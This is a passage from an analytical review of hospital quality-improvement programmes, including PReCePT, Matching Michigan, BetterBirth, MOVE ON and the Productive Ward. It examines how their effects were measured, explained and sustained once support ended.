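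In *Implementation of national guidelines on antenatal magnesium sulfate for neonatal neuroprotection*, Edwards, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues (2025) then followed the units for four years. Use of the drug in England rose from 65.8% in 2017 to 85.5% in 2022. They attribute 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7–8.9) of this 19.7-point rise to the programme. The headline figures in this peer-reviewed article are the same as those in their 2024 preprint, posted nine months earlier.

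### What the 5.8 points mean

National use had been climbing steeply before the programme, from around 20% in 2014. Edwards and colleagues therefore fitted one trend to the monthly figures before the programme and another to those after it, with a possible jump in between. After adjustment for differences in the mothers and babies, they found:

- a jump of 5.8 points when the programme began;
- almost no further rise afterwards (0.02 points a month);
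- a slope 0.87 points a month lower than before.

Before the programme, use was rising by about 0.89 points a month. At that rate, it would have gained the 5.8 points in 6.7 months (5.8 ÷ 0.87). After that, actual use was lower than it would have been if the old trend had continued in a straight line.

The old trend could not have continued for long, because it would have passed 100% within three years. The gain from the programme depends on what would have happened without it. For their economic analysis, Edwards and colleagues counted a benefit only until the old trend would have caught up with the programme's results. The average gain was 3.0 percentage points over seven months, or 64 more babies treated out of 2,136. With a more realistic trend that flattens as it nears 100%, they estimated a gain of 2.9 points over ten months, or 92 more babies out of 3,129.

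The programme probably brought forward, by less than a year, an increase that was already under way. If treating 37 mothers prevents one case of cerebral palsy, that means about two fewer cases. Edwards and colleagues still estimated an 89% chance that the programme was cost-effective, because a single case is so costly and the whole programme cost about £937,000.

The estimate for the first year is also less certain than it first appeared. The original evaluation found a gain of 6.3 points (2.6 to 10.0), while the longer study's model gives 3.1 points for the same year (−1.3 to 7.4). The estimate became statistically significant only once the third year of data was included. The two evaluations modelled the background trend differently, and when the trend is steep, the estimated gain is sensitive to such choices.

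However, PReCePT itself contributed to the earlier trend. The five-hospital project helped to get magnesium sulfate into the national audit of newborn care and published its results in 2017. That same year, organisers were already discussing the national programme with maternity units. A study that treats all improvement before 2018 as background attributes none of it to the project.

The attributed gain was small partly because England had less room to improve. The five hospitals started at 21%, whereas England as a whole started at about 66%. For about 10% of eligible babies in England in 2022, staff recorded that the birth happened too fast to give the drug, so 85.5% may be close to a practical limit, although some units report more than 90%. Units without neonatal intensive care, which tended to start lower, improved by 9.1 points, compared with 4.1 points in units that had it.

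### Scotland and Wales

Scotland and Wales did not have the national programme, but their hospitals improved about as much:

| | About 2014 | 2017 | 2022 | Rise from 2017 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 20% | 65.8% | 85.5% | 19.7 points |
| Scotland | 40% | 62.3% | 81.4% | 19.1 points |
| Wales | 10% | 61.6% | 86.6% | 25.0 points |

PReCePT appears to have added nothing on these figures alone, much as Matching Michigan appeared to add little to a decline that was already happening, but Scotland and Wales are poor comparison groups. Both had their own projects to increase use of the drug, and people there downloaded the English materials, 66 times in Wales and 32 times in Scotland. The three countries also had different trends before 2018. The numbers are also small. Wales had 162 eligible mothers in 2017, so chance alone could move its figure by seven or eight percentage points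 in either direction.

Edwards and colleagues say that use seemed to rise faster in England for the first two years, after which the three countries converged. That would fit a programme that sped up the rise without changing the level it reached. However, they judged the trends by eye from the graph, because the data did not allow a formal test.

### Whether the gains lasted

Use of magnesium sulphate in England fell slightly from 2020 until at least the end of 2022. Pandemic staff shortages and women arriving at hospital later are more likely causes than the programme's effect wearing off, which the preprint raised as a possibility. Antenatal steroids, an older treatment for the same mothers, were not part of PReCePT, yet their use fell in almost exactly the same way.

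More recent data support this. In *Antenatal magnesium sulphate for neuroprotection of preterm babies*, Edwards, Scott and colleagues (2026) report that use in England averaged 86.5% from the start of the programme to the end of 2024, compared with 48.3% in the years before it. This comparison overstates the rise because 17.8% of the earlier records lacked data on whether the mother had the drug.

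They also found that some inequalities narrowed. Before the programme, mothers in the north of England had 40% lower odds of treatment than mothers in the south. Afterwards the odds were 13% lower, with an interval from 30% lower to 8% higher, so a moderate gap may remain. The gap between richer and poorer areas disappeared. The programme may have helped, but some narrowing was likely anyway because the units that were ahead had little room left to improve.

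### The trial of extra support

Within the national programme, researchers ran a randomised trial to test whether units needed more help. They chose 40 units where no more than 70% of eligible mothers were getting the drug. Staff in 27 units got the standard programme, while those in the other 13 also got coaching in improvement methods, another 90 hours of midwife time, about 104 hours of a senior doctor's time and joint events with other units. The extra support cost almost £17,000 per unit.

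| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard support | 68.1% | 83.7% |
| Extra support | 64.3% | 84.8% |

After adjustment for the units' starting levels, use was 0.84 percentage points lower with extra support (interval from 5.0 lower to 3.4 higher), which rules out a large benefit. The trial's planners had expected a difference of about 40 points because they assumed that use would be only 38% in units with standard support. It was already 68% in those units by the time the trial began, so a 40-point gain was impossible.

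The two groups also differed less than planned. The standard package paid for 1.7 hours of staff time a week, but midwives reported spending 3.4 hours. In the other group they spent 5.6 hours, close to the 5.5 that the trial funded. Some of the apparent success of the cheaper package therefore depended on unpaid work, which a health system cannot always count on. Because every unit had a midwife champion, the trial does not show what a champion adds.

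*Scaling up an intervention to protect preterm infants from neurodevelopmental disabilities* (Redwood, Pithara-McKeown and colleagues, 2023) uses interviews with 72 people to explore why the standard package had been enough. The drug is easy to give, but it was unclear who was responsible for it. Midwives and obstetricians give it to the mother, but it benefits the baby, who is the neonatal team's patient. The maternity and neonatal teams often kept separate records and sometimes worked in different parts of the hospital. One neonatologist said that before PReCePT, neonatal doctors had been trying to tell obstetricians how to treat their own patients.

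All the units made the practical changes. They rewrote guidelines, added prompts to patients' notes, put everything needed for the infusion in a grab box, and reviewed cases in which a mother should have had the drug but didn't. Some staff had insisted that they already gave it routinely, until they saw from their own figures that they didn't. These changes came from the shared materials, so units did not need a coach to make them.

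Changing how the two teams worked together was harder. Units with extra support did this more often, because the support paid for midwives, obstetricians and neonatal doctors to meet. In units with standard support, one midwife tended to do the work, often in her own time, and it went well mainly where the teams already had a good relationship. Midwives also helped each other through a social media group, and staff from the two trial groups were in contact, which would have reduced any difference between the groups.

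Redwood and colleagues conclude that minimal support is enough where teamwork is already strong, and that other units need more. This is a sensible explanation of the trial's result, but the trial did not test it, because it did not compare the effect of extra support in units with good and poor teamwork. Redwood and colleagues also say that units with extra support were more likely to keep their gains, but the trial found similar trends in both groups, over a follow-up of only nine months after the start-up period.

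### Why one roll-out looks like a success and the other does not

PReCePT has a much better reputation than Ontario's checklist policy, partly because of the practice each one promoted. A mother either gets magnesium sulfate or she doesn't, and the drug should protect the baby whether or not the staff believe in it. A completed checklist looks the same in the records whether the team paid close attention or none.

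But the difference also comes from what researchers measured. They judged PReCePT by a process measure, the share of mothers who got the drug, and the checklist by an outcome measure, deaths. Ontario would have looked like one of the most successful roll-outs in health care if they had measured use of the checklist, because nearly every hospital reported 99% or 100% use. If they had judged PReCePT by cases of cerebral palsy, it would probably have shown no effect. Perhaps 150 to 200 of the 2,136 babies in the main economic analysis would develop the condition, so researchers could not have detected a reduction of two cases. Edwards and colleagues recommend counting the cases prevented, but estimating the effect of the programme alone this way would be very difficult.

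Judging PReCePT by its process measure was reasonable because earlier trials had shown that the drug works, so each additional mother treated has a known average benefit. There was no equivalent evidence for the checklist, so records of its use could not show that it reduced deaths. A health system that spreads a change in how people communicate therefore needs to check outcomes as well, and to have someone observe how staff use it in practice.

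Either roll-out could have produced clearer evidence at little extra cost. In Ontario, observers could have watched a sample of operations in each hospital during the first three months to see whether teams were using the checklist or only recording that they had. Edwards and colleagues say that programmes like PReCePT should ideally begin as randomised or stepped-wedge trials, but that political deadlines and limited funds usually prevent this. However, English hospitals started PReCePT at different times, between April 2018 and October 2020. If the organisers had chosen the order at random, they would have had a stepped-wedge trial, and researchers would not have had to guess how long the old trend would have continued.

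## Observation and interviews inside hospitals

Infection rates can show that harm fell, but not what staff did differently. Compliance records don't reliably show this either, because staff can tick off steps on a checklist without doing them.

In ethnography, researchers spend days or weeks in a workplace, watching people do their ordinary work and asking them about it. They can see whether staff carried out a safety programme, find out why some did not, and notice what else was changing, but they can't estimate how many infections the programme prevented.

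A group led by Mary Dixon-Woods, then at the University of Leicester, did much of this work on central-line programmes. The group proposed a theory of why the Michigan project had worked and sent observers into English ICUs during Matching Michigan.

### Six explanations for Michigan's success

Popular accounts often credited Keystone's results to a simple checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, feared that hospitals would copy the checklist and leave out whatever had made it work. They compare this to the "cargo cults" described by the physicist Richard Feynman, in which islanders built imitation runways after a war and waited for planes that never landed. They propose six mechanisms:

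1. Hospitals joined because others were joining. Forty ICUs signed up after an invitation in the hospital association's newsletter, more asked to take part as word spread, and the project eventually covered 85% of the state's ICU beds. Sociologists call this tendency of similar organisations to copy each other institutional isomorphism.
2. The units became a community whose members felt obliged to one another. As many as 500 people attended the workshops, which came to include a cocktail hour, and the organisers gave out T-shirts listing every participating hospital.
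3. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, not a normal risk of intensive care. The organisers told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed them how much infection rates varied between ICUs.
4. The project's tools changed attitudes as well as practice. The supply cart saved doctors time, and stocking it also showed staff that the hospital would put money and effort into preventing infections.
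5. Data put pressure on units to improve. Each hospital could compare its own rate with anonymous figures from the others, and some teams identified themselves to each other so that they could discuss the differences.
6. The leaders used some coercion. When an ICU did not send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed they asked the ICU to withdraw. No hospital withdrew. Nurses could also phone the project team if a doctor refused to follow the checklist. None did, but some reported that threatening to call worked well.

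Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed this theory after the results were known. Three social scientists studied the original protocol and interviewed two of the project's leaders, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, and all five then agreed on an explanation. Nobody had observed the units during the project, because there was no money for it. The five call their conclusions "well-informed hypotheses" and did not test them against data.

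The theory is still useful to anyone copying the project, because much of what it describes was not in the protocol. The leaders added the cocktail hour and the calls to chief executives as they went along. They also dropped the protocol's Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles, in which staff repeatedly test small changes. Instead, they specified which elements were essential and let each ICU write its own checklist around them, an approach much like the compromise on adaptation described earlier.

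But a theory based on one successful programme can't show which of its features caused the success. Other collaboratives may have had equally sociable workshops and had no effect. The theory also explains the average result across Michigan but not the differences between units, so it does little to predict which hospitals will struggle.

### What observers saw in England

In England, Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 19 adult ICUs while the Matching Michigan programme was running, 17 of which were taking part. They spent about 910 hours in the units, or about 48 hours in each, and interviewed 98 staff. If the units had as many central lines as the median Michigan unit, fewer than one new infection would be expected in all 910 hours, even at the infection rate at the start of the programme, so the researchers had to judge the programme by what staff did and said.

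The researchers grouped the 17 participating units by how far staff credited the programme for their current practice:

- In one "transformed" unit, staff said it had radically improved their care.
- In five "boosted" units, they said it had strengthened work already under way.
- In 11 "low impact" units, they gave it little or no credit.

A low-impact unit did not necessarily provide poor care. Some followed the recommended practices closely but had learned them from earlier campaigns.

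Staff in the transformed unit had tried to reduce infections before, with little success. When they began counting infections for the programme, they were shocked by how high their rate was. A young consultant brought doctors and nurses together to change how the unit inserted lines. At first the team chose senior nurses to observe insertions, because they would be more confident about interrupting. The consultants had nurses observe their own insertions too, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. The unit reported that its rate fell to zero.

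Regression to the mean could explain some of that fall, but the observers found that staff followed the recommended practices very consistently, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Staff in the low-impact units often thought they had already solved the problem. In one unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". These units responded to the programme mainly or only by setting up a system to count infections, and the counts did not always prompt improvement. Some units dismissed a high rate as bad data, while others took a low rate as proof that they needed no change, though their counts were not always accurate enough to show this.

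The observations help explain why infections fell no faster in participating units than in those waiting to join. Staff in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, knew the line-care bundle and used it widely. They routinely cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine and consistently washed their hands well. The technical part of the programme therefore had little to add in many units.

Staff in only eight of the 17 participating units understood that they should complete the checklist during line insertion, and only two units did so consistently. One junior doctor described inserting lines wearing just gloves because one consultant would not allow anything else.

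Most of the 17 units hardly attempted Matching Michigan's culture programme, which was largely the same as CUSP. Only three handed out the safety survey, only three displayed their infection rates where staff could see them, and 11 struggled to involve an executive. Matching Michigan is therefore a poor test of whether changing a unit's culture reduces infections.

### How the English programme differed from Michigan's

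Dixon-Woods and colleagues list differences between the two programmes, including these:

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All units together, with weekly calls for six weeks | Four clusters, each starting with training in data collection |
| Meetings | State-wide workshops every six months, lasting 1.5 to 2 days with an overnight stay | Two training events per cluster, each lasting half a day or a day |
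| Later contact | Regular calls with 100 to 200 people | Calls that stopped because few joined, and poorly attended webinars |
| Order of work | Culture programme first, then pneumonia and line infections | Data collection first, then the rest in any order, with nothing on pneumonia |
| Line-care practices | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Leadership | Hospital association and a university from another state | Government agency |
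| Counting infections | The project asked for infection-control staff independent of the ICU | Each ICU chose its own method |

The meetings mattered because they let units compare themselves with others. English participants valued hearing from their peers at the training events, but the units did not meet again. Staff in most of the 19 ICUs believed their practice was normal, although practices varied considerably. A doctor who has never seen another unit use the checklist at the bedside has little reason to think filling it in later is unusual.

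Government leadership made some staff suspicious. Hospitals had been reporting MRSA infections to a national agency since 2001, inspectors had gained new powers over infection control in 2006, and from 2009 some hospitals' income depended partly on showing compliance. The organisers promised to use the infection data only for learning, but some staff expected them to use it to judge or shame hospitals. A senior ICU doctor and a senior ICU nurse helped lead the programme, but it still seemed to come from above.

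Central authority also had advantages. Leaders in the boosted units used the national programme to ask for resources and to convince reluctant colleagues that they now had to comply. In *A national infection in critical care quality improvement programme for England*, a survey of 763 staff across the UK, most of them ICU doctors, 94.4% supported a national system for monitoring infections and 63.5% wanted data collection to be mandatory. People who cared about infections were probably more likely to respond, so the figures may overstate support. But they suggest that staff disliked how earlier governments had used the data more than being required to collect it.

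Existing policy had the clearest effect. In Michigan, the organisers could present the checklist as something new. In England, the programme added only a hat and mask to the insertion practices already recommended, and some consultants thought there was little evidence for either. Local leaders had to persuade colleagues to join a programme that seemed to add little except paperwork.

With only two programmes and so many differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think Matching Michigan might have achieved more if it had reproduced the mechanisms behind Keystone as well as its components. This is plausible, but the organisers could not have used the six-part theory, which was published in June 2011, three months after their programme ended. Better workshops would also have made little difference in units that already followed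 the bundle closely.

### Why a few successes are hard to see

An invented example shows how a programme could help some units without visibly changing the national result. Suppose it cut infections by 60% in the transformed unit, by 20% in each of the five boosted units, and not at all in the other 11. If every unit started with the same number of infections, the average reduction would be:

(1 × 60% + 5 × 20% + 11 × 0%) ÷ 17 = about 9%

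If the infection rate would have fallen from 3.7 to 1.6 per 1,000 line days even without the programme, it would fall to about 1.45 with it. In a unit with 500 line days a quarter, the programme would therefore prevent about one extra infection every three years.

Even with no background trend, a study would need roughly 1,600 infections in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% difference. If 200 ICUs each had 500 line days a quarter and averaged 2 infections per 1,000 line days, they would record only about 1,600 infections in total over two years. Researchers could easily miss a benefit of this size, even though one unit would have improved dramatically.

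The percentages are made up, and the ethnography can't supply real ones. Staff may wrongly credit the programme for their unit's improvement or fail to recognise its effect. The researchers also chose the 17 units to cover different locations, sizes and kinds of patient, so the proportions may not hold for the whole country. Even if the sample were random, finding that 6 of 17 units benefited would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 62%.

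### How units counted infections

The same fieldwork raised doubts about the infection rates. In *What Counts*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) examined how ICUs produced the figures they sent to the programme. The units had the same written definitions but differed in how they collected data, which blood samples they sent to the laboratory, and how they decided where an infection had come from.

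Dixon-Woods explains in *What counts*, a blog post about the study, that the programme used two definitions of infection. A "catheter-associated" infection required one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the line was the source. A "catheter-related" infection required matching bacteria in two samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body. Two samples give better proof, but many English laboratories were not equipped to run the tests, so most reported infections depended on a doctor's judgement.

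Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out patients at low risk, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery. These choices can change the rate considerably, as in this invented ICU:

| Patients counted | Infections | Line days | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
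| Everyone | 2 | 500 | 4.0 |
| Without low-risk patients | 2 | 400 | 5.0 |
| Without complex patients | 1 | 450 | 2.2 |

The care is identical in all three rows, but one rate is more than twice another.

In Infection Control Today's *Research Highlights Variable Methods of Reporting Central Line Infections* (2012), Dixon-Woods says that doctors also wanted better evidence to report a suspected line infection outside the hospital than to treat it. Some patients therefore received treatment for an infection that never appeared in the figures.

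Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that the variation was "largely artless rather than artful", meaning that it came mostly from staff making reasonable decisions in different ways, not from cheating. However, people who manipulate figures are unlikely to do so in front of a researcher. The organisers had also promised not to use the data to judge hospitals, so the finding may not apply where money or a manager's job depends on the rate.

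A league table of ICUs based on these rates would partly reflect differences in how they counted infections. *Lining Up* (2013), the Health Foundation's summary of research it funded, advises policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. England's final rate is also weak evidence that it "matched" Michigan, because ICU doctors usually decided what counted as an infection in England, while Michigan's Keystone project had asked for independent infection-control staff to decide.

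Comparing large groups of units is safer because differences in how they count can partly cancel out. If each cluster in Matching Michigan had a similar mix of strict and lenient counters, the finding that waiting units improved just as fast may still be correct. Comparing a unit with its own past is also safer if staff keep counting in the same way, but starting a programme can change how they count. Sixteen of the 17 participating units set up their counting systems because of Matching Michigan. If their doctors gradually demanded stronger proof of infection, the reported infection rate would fall even if just as many patients became infected.

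### Limits of the explanations

The observers' visits were snapshots that may have missed later changes, and the observers did not audit practice systematically. They could not verify the infection rates that some units gave them. The interview sample was also skewed towards senior staff. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, based on the same fieldwork, reports that 34 of the 98 interviewees were consultants and 28 were senior nurses. Only 14 were junior doctors, although junior doctors inserted most of the lines.

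A result is easy to explain once it is known. If infections had fallen much faster in participating units, the researchers could have used the same notes to credit the inspiring training events, the respected clinical leaders and the authority of a national programme. The detailed observations, such as how many units used the checklist correctly, are therefore stronger evidence than the account of why the programme disappointed.

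Some of the researchers had also helped run the programmes they were explaining. Goeschel and Pronovost led Keystone and co-wrote the theory of its success. Julian Bion, a co-author of the English ethnography, was Matching Michigan's clinical lead, and the agency running the programme paid his employer for his time. He told Infection Control Today that the fall in infections was "a very impressive result". The ethnography, which discloses his role, is much less flattering, and other researchers carried out the observations. But it also concludes that the programme's interventions "work" and attributes the disappointing result to delivery and context. A programme's leader might well prefer that conclusion, and the study was not designed to test it.

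### Later evaluations

More recent research supports parts of this account. The process evaluation of the EPOCH trial found a similarly uneven response to training. Counting problems also occur outside ICUs. In *Measurement of harms in community care*, Brewster, Tarrant and colleagues (2017) studied an NHS tool meant to record harm in every setting, and found that community services had particular difficulty measuring it. Carolyn Tarrant also worked on the ICU study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

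The PReCePT interviews suggest that residential workshops like Michigan's are not always necessary, because most maternity units managed without anything similar. But PReCePT involved giving a drug, which requires less agreement among senior doctors than letting a nurse stop a consultant halfway through a procedure. A health system may therefore need Michigan's expensive community-building only for practices that change who has authority over whom.

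## What happened after support ended

Most of the studies described so far stopped measuring while hospitals were still getting some support. Keystone's infection rates stayed low for ten years, for example, but its support never fully stopped. PReCePT comes closer to testing whether effects last without support, since use of magnesium sulfate was still high four years after the programme began. A few other studies kept measuring after coaches left, a collaborative closed, funding ran out or hospitals no longer had to report their results. In most of them, staff did less of what the programme had taught them. It is much harder to tell whether patients were worse off as a result.

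### Coaching for birth attendants in India

The BetterBirth programme helped staff in government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India, to use the World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Kodkany and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of the programme that enrolled 157,689 women. Researchers matched 120 facilities in 60 pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to get the programme.

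Nurses from outside the facility coached the birth attendants for eight months, starting with two full-day visits a week and tapering to one a month. Facilities received an average of 42 of the 43 planned visits. The programme provided no money, clinical training or supplies apart from paper copies of the checklist. Each facility named a member of its own staff to continue the coaching.

In 15 of the pairs, independent observers recorded how many of 18 essential practices staff carried out. They did this two months after the programme began, when coaching was most intensive, and again at 12 months, four months after it had ended:

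| | Programme, 2 months | Programme, 12 months | Control, 2 months | Control, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the 18 practices | 72.8% | 61.7% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Oxytocin (a drug that reduces bleeding) within a minute of birth | 79.5% | 53.9% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| Mother's blood pressure taken | 67.8% | 37.7% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| Clean hands just before the birth | 35.3% | 12.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
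| Checklist used within an hour after birth | 74.3% | 35.1% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, so a little over half of the programme's effect on practice remained. Some practices fell much more than the average. Hand hygiene, which takes fresh effort at every birth, fell by about two thirds. Five of the 18 items, such as having a cord tie ready, were in place for more than 90% of births in both groups, so they had little to do with the programme.

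Use of the checklist also fell faster than use of most of the practices on it, which suggests that some staff were working from memory. Semrau and colleagues did not collect data on why staff stopped using the checklist, but they suggest that facilities may have run out of copies, or that staff may have lost enthusiasm or thought they already knew the items.

Two rounds of observation can't show when the decline began. Coaching had already become less frequent by the fifth month, so practice may have started to slip before the coaches left. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) found that staff carried out more of the practices when coaching was frequent. That fits a gradual decline, but coaching was most frequent early in the programme, so its effect is hard to separate from the passage of time. Barnhart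 and colleagues also date the later observations to between 13 and 17 months after coaching began. If that is right, the decline took somewhat longer than four months.

The programme had no measurable effect on health. Within a week of the birth, 15.1% of women in the programme facilities and 15.3% in the control facilities had died, had a severe complication or lost the baby (relative risk 0.99, 95% interval 0.83–1.18). The result was much the same during intensive coaching, during the tapering and after the coaches had left. BetterBirth therefore shows practice fading, but it can't show how that affects patients' health, because the programme had no detectable benefit in the first place.

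Semrau and colleagues firmly maintain that the practices are worth doing, since each has its own supporting evidence. They think adherence may have been too low even at its peak, and that facilities may have lacked the skills, supplies and management to deal with complications. This is plausible, especially for hand hygiene, but the trial did not test it.

### Stillbirths while observers were present

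A later meta-analysis offers some support for the idea that the checklist works if staff use it. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) combined BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials, in Indonesia and Pakistan. About 95% of the mothers and babies were from BetterBirth, the Indian trial. Deaths did not differ between the groups in the combined data.

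Where and when observers were recording care, however, facilities assigned to the checklist had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births than control facilities (95% interval 1.1 to 18.5). For births in which staff used the checklist, Kaplan and colleagues estimate a reduction of 14.5 per 1,000 (1.7 to 27.2).

The second figure is a complier average causal effect, meaning the effect among those who did what the programme asked. It is easiest to explain with the results for birth practices. Facilities assigned to the checklist carried out 24 percentage points more of the recommended practices than the controls. Staff used the checklist in about 60% of births. If the programme made no difference to the other 40%, the whole gain must have come from the births in which staff used it:

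24 ÷ 0.60 = 40 percentage points

Kaplan and colleagues apply the same idea with a two-stage regression and also estimate 40 points. For stillbirths, the change from 9.8 to 14.5 implies that staff used the checklist in about two thirds of births.

This method is better than comparing sites that complied with sites that did not, because it starts from the randomised groups, and a well-run facility is as likely to be in one group as in the other. But it adds no new evidence that the checklist works, because it attributes the same difference between the groups to a smaller number of births. It also assumes that the programme could help only through the checklist. In India, coaches also pressed managers to obtain missing supplies, and if this helped mothers whose midwives did not use the checklist, the estimate of 14.5 is too high.

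There are also reasons to doubt the fall of 9.8 stillbirths per 1,000 births. The facilities started with about 16 per 1,000, so the checklist would have had to prevent more than half of them, which is a lot to expect. The combined rate of stillbirths and early newborn deaths was not significantly lower in the same months. Many of the practices that improved, such as skin-to-skin contact and taking the baby's temperature, also come too late to prevent a stillbirth. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that checking the mother's blood pressure and using oxytocin more appropriately during labour could explain the reduction.

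If the effect is real, it may depend on observers being present. Both groups had observers, so their presence alone does not explain the difference, but they may have prompted staff who had a checklist to use it properly. If so, a health system could lose the benefit when the observers leave, even if every facility still has the checklist. Another trial, in several sub-Saharan African countries, may help settle whether the reduction was real.

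### Hospitals that had to carry on alone

BetterBirth relied on outside coaches, but support from a hospital's own staff can also end. MOVE ON (Mobilization of Vulnerable Elders in Ontario) is a Canadian programme to get older hospital patients out of bed, because long bed rest weakens them. Staff assess each patient within 24 hours of admission and help them to move at least three times a day. The programme had encouraging results in 14 hospitals, and *Can the effects of the mobilization of vulnerable elders in Ontario* (Moore, Liu and colleagues, 2019) then tested it on new kinds of ward in seven hospitals.

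Over eight weeks, staff each had one or two hours of teaching and up to an hour of coaching. The research grant paid only for the evaluation, so the hospitals provided the staff and materials themselves. Two days a week, auditors counted the patients who were out of bed, starting ten weeks before the programme and continuing until 20 weeks after it ended.

The main analysis left out one hospital where 91% of patients were already getting up. In all six other hospitals, the share of patients out of bed rose during the first eight weeks after the programme. It then began to fall in three and kept rising in the other three. By the end, an estimated 6.9% more patients were out of bed than before the programme, but the interval runs from 1.0% fewer to 14.8% more.

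Some hospitals continued their training and other activities for a couple of months after the official end. The decline therefore began at about the time the last of the help stopped, as one would expect if staff needed it. However, Moore and colleagues divided the follow-up period at that point only after seeing the decline, which makes the timing less convincing.

Moore and colleagues explain the difference between hospitals mainly by leadership. The three that kept improving had committed senior managers and engaged staff, while two of the others had lacked both "from the beginning". But the researchers had interviewed managers before the programme and chosen the hospitals partly for their strong leadership support. Six of the seven had also shown some evidence of support among frontline staff. Either the interviews were poor at detecting commitment, or the researchers judged it differently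 once they knew the results. Either way, a health system would struggle to use leadership support to predict which hospitals will keep a programme going.

Other hospitals have kept their results for longer while doing less of the programme. Between 2006 and 2009, 33 Dutch hospitals joined a collaborative to help patients recover faster from bowel surgery. The programme has 14 elements, including eating solid food and getting out of bed soon after the operation. Ament, Gillissen and colleagues (2014), in *Identification of promising strategies to sustain improvements in hospital practice*, report what had happened three to six years later in ten of them:

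| | End of the collaborative | Three to six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Average adherence to the programme | 75% | 67% |
| Hospitals where adherence fell | | 7 of 10 |
| Hospitals where recovery took no longer than before | | 8 of 9 with data |
| Hospitals where patients stayed longer | | 7 of 10 |

Staff followed less of the programme, but patients usually took no longer than before to regain basic functions such as eating and walking. This resembles the hypothetical Programme D in the first section, where the practice faded and the benefit remained. The later patients were older and had more complex conditions, which should have slowed their recovery, but more of them had keyhole surgery, which may have offset this. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether these patients would have recovered faster if staff had followed the whole programme.

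Part of the fall in adherence may also be due to regression to the mean, because Ament and colleagues studied only hospitals that had done well in the collaborative's final results. Adherence later fell in all seven hospitals that had scored above 70% and rose in all three that had scored below it, which fits this explanation. However, the average fall of eight points suggests that some of the decline was real.

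### The Productive Ward after ten years

England's Productive Ward programme shows what can remain after a decade. It aimed to give nurses more time with patients by letting ward teams reorganise their own work, for example by moving supplies closer to where they used them or redesigning shift handovers. The NHS launched it nationally in January 2008, and the government soon added £50 million. By 2012, about 70% of acute wards in the UK were reportedly using it.

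For *Exploring the sustainability of quality improvement interventions in healthcare organisations*, Robert, Sarre and colleagues (2019) visited six hospitals in 2017 and 2018. They interviewed 88 people and observed 12 wards, looking for 18 routines that the programme might have left behind. Seven were present on every ward, including a system for flagging patients who had missed their regular checks. Three were absent from every ward, including an up-to-date chart of visits by executives and other senior staff to discuss the programme.

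The storage systems and display boards had also lasted, but some boards showed data that were out of date or hard to understand, and ward teams seldom seemed to discuss them. The same was true of some "safety crosses", calendars on which staff mark each day that a patient comes to harm. An inspector who checked only for the required displays could conclude that such a ward was still running the programme.

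Ward teams had mostly stopped finding and fixing their own problems, which was the programme's central activity. Funding typically lasted two years, which was too short for most hospitals to complete the programme as designed. As money and time ran out, project leaders began to impose solutions instead of letting ward staff devise them. Robert and colleagues found that work on the programme quickly stopped once staff realised that nobody in the hospital was paying attention to it. Audits that hospitals had designed themselves seemed to help keep the work going.

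Programmes also declined for reasons other than lost funding. In one hospital, a new executive team chose a different improvement method, and in another the programme effectively ended after a move to a new building. Infectious outbreaks can have a similar effect, and Moore and colleagues mention them among the reasons some MOVE ON hospitals did not keep improving. A programme that depends on spare staff time is vulnerable to any disruption that uses up that time, even while it still has support.

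Robert and colleagues conclude that five of the six hospitals had seen some form of lasting impact, a generous standard that even a storage system can meet. The hospitals had also run other improvement projects, so the researchers could not always tell which changes came from the Productive Ward. Few measurements were available from before the hospitals started it. The study is therefore good evidence about which routines survived, but it provides little evidence about whether patients were safer.

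### When hospitals no longer had to report

Some programmes rely on public reporting instead of coaching. The US Surgical Care Improvement Project (SCIP) published how often hospitals followed recommended practices for preventing infection after surgery. One measure was whether surgeons stopped preventive antibiotics on time, which for heart surgery meant within 48 hours. Continuing them longer does not prevent more infections, but it can damage the kidneys and encourage resistant bacteria.

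In Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, trained reviewers checked patients' records by hand, and compliance with measures to prevent surgical site infections rose above 95%. Branch-Elliman, Elwy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing the sustainability of compliance with surgical site infection prophylaxis* that the Surgical Care Improvement Project (SCIP) ended in 2015 because the reviews were expensive and there was little left to gain. They planned to test whether surgeons would return to their old habits.

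*Compliance with Surgical Care Improvement Project (SCIP) Antimicrobial Prophylaxis Metrics* (Mull, Golenbock and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports results for heart surgery at 39 VA hospitals. Compliance was about 98% and did not change overall between 2011 and 2019, although it dipped slightly but statistically significantly in the year that reporting ended. Most hospitals had similar results before and after, and some improved.

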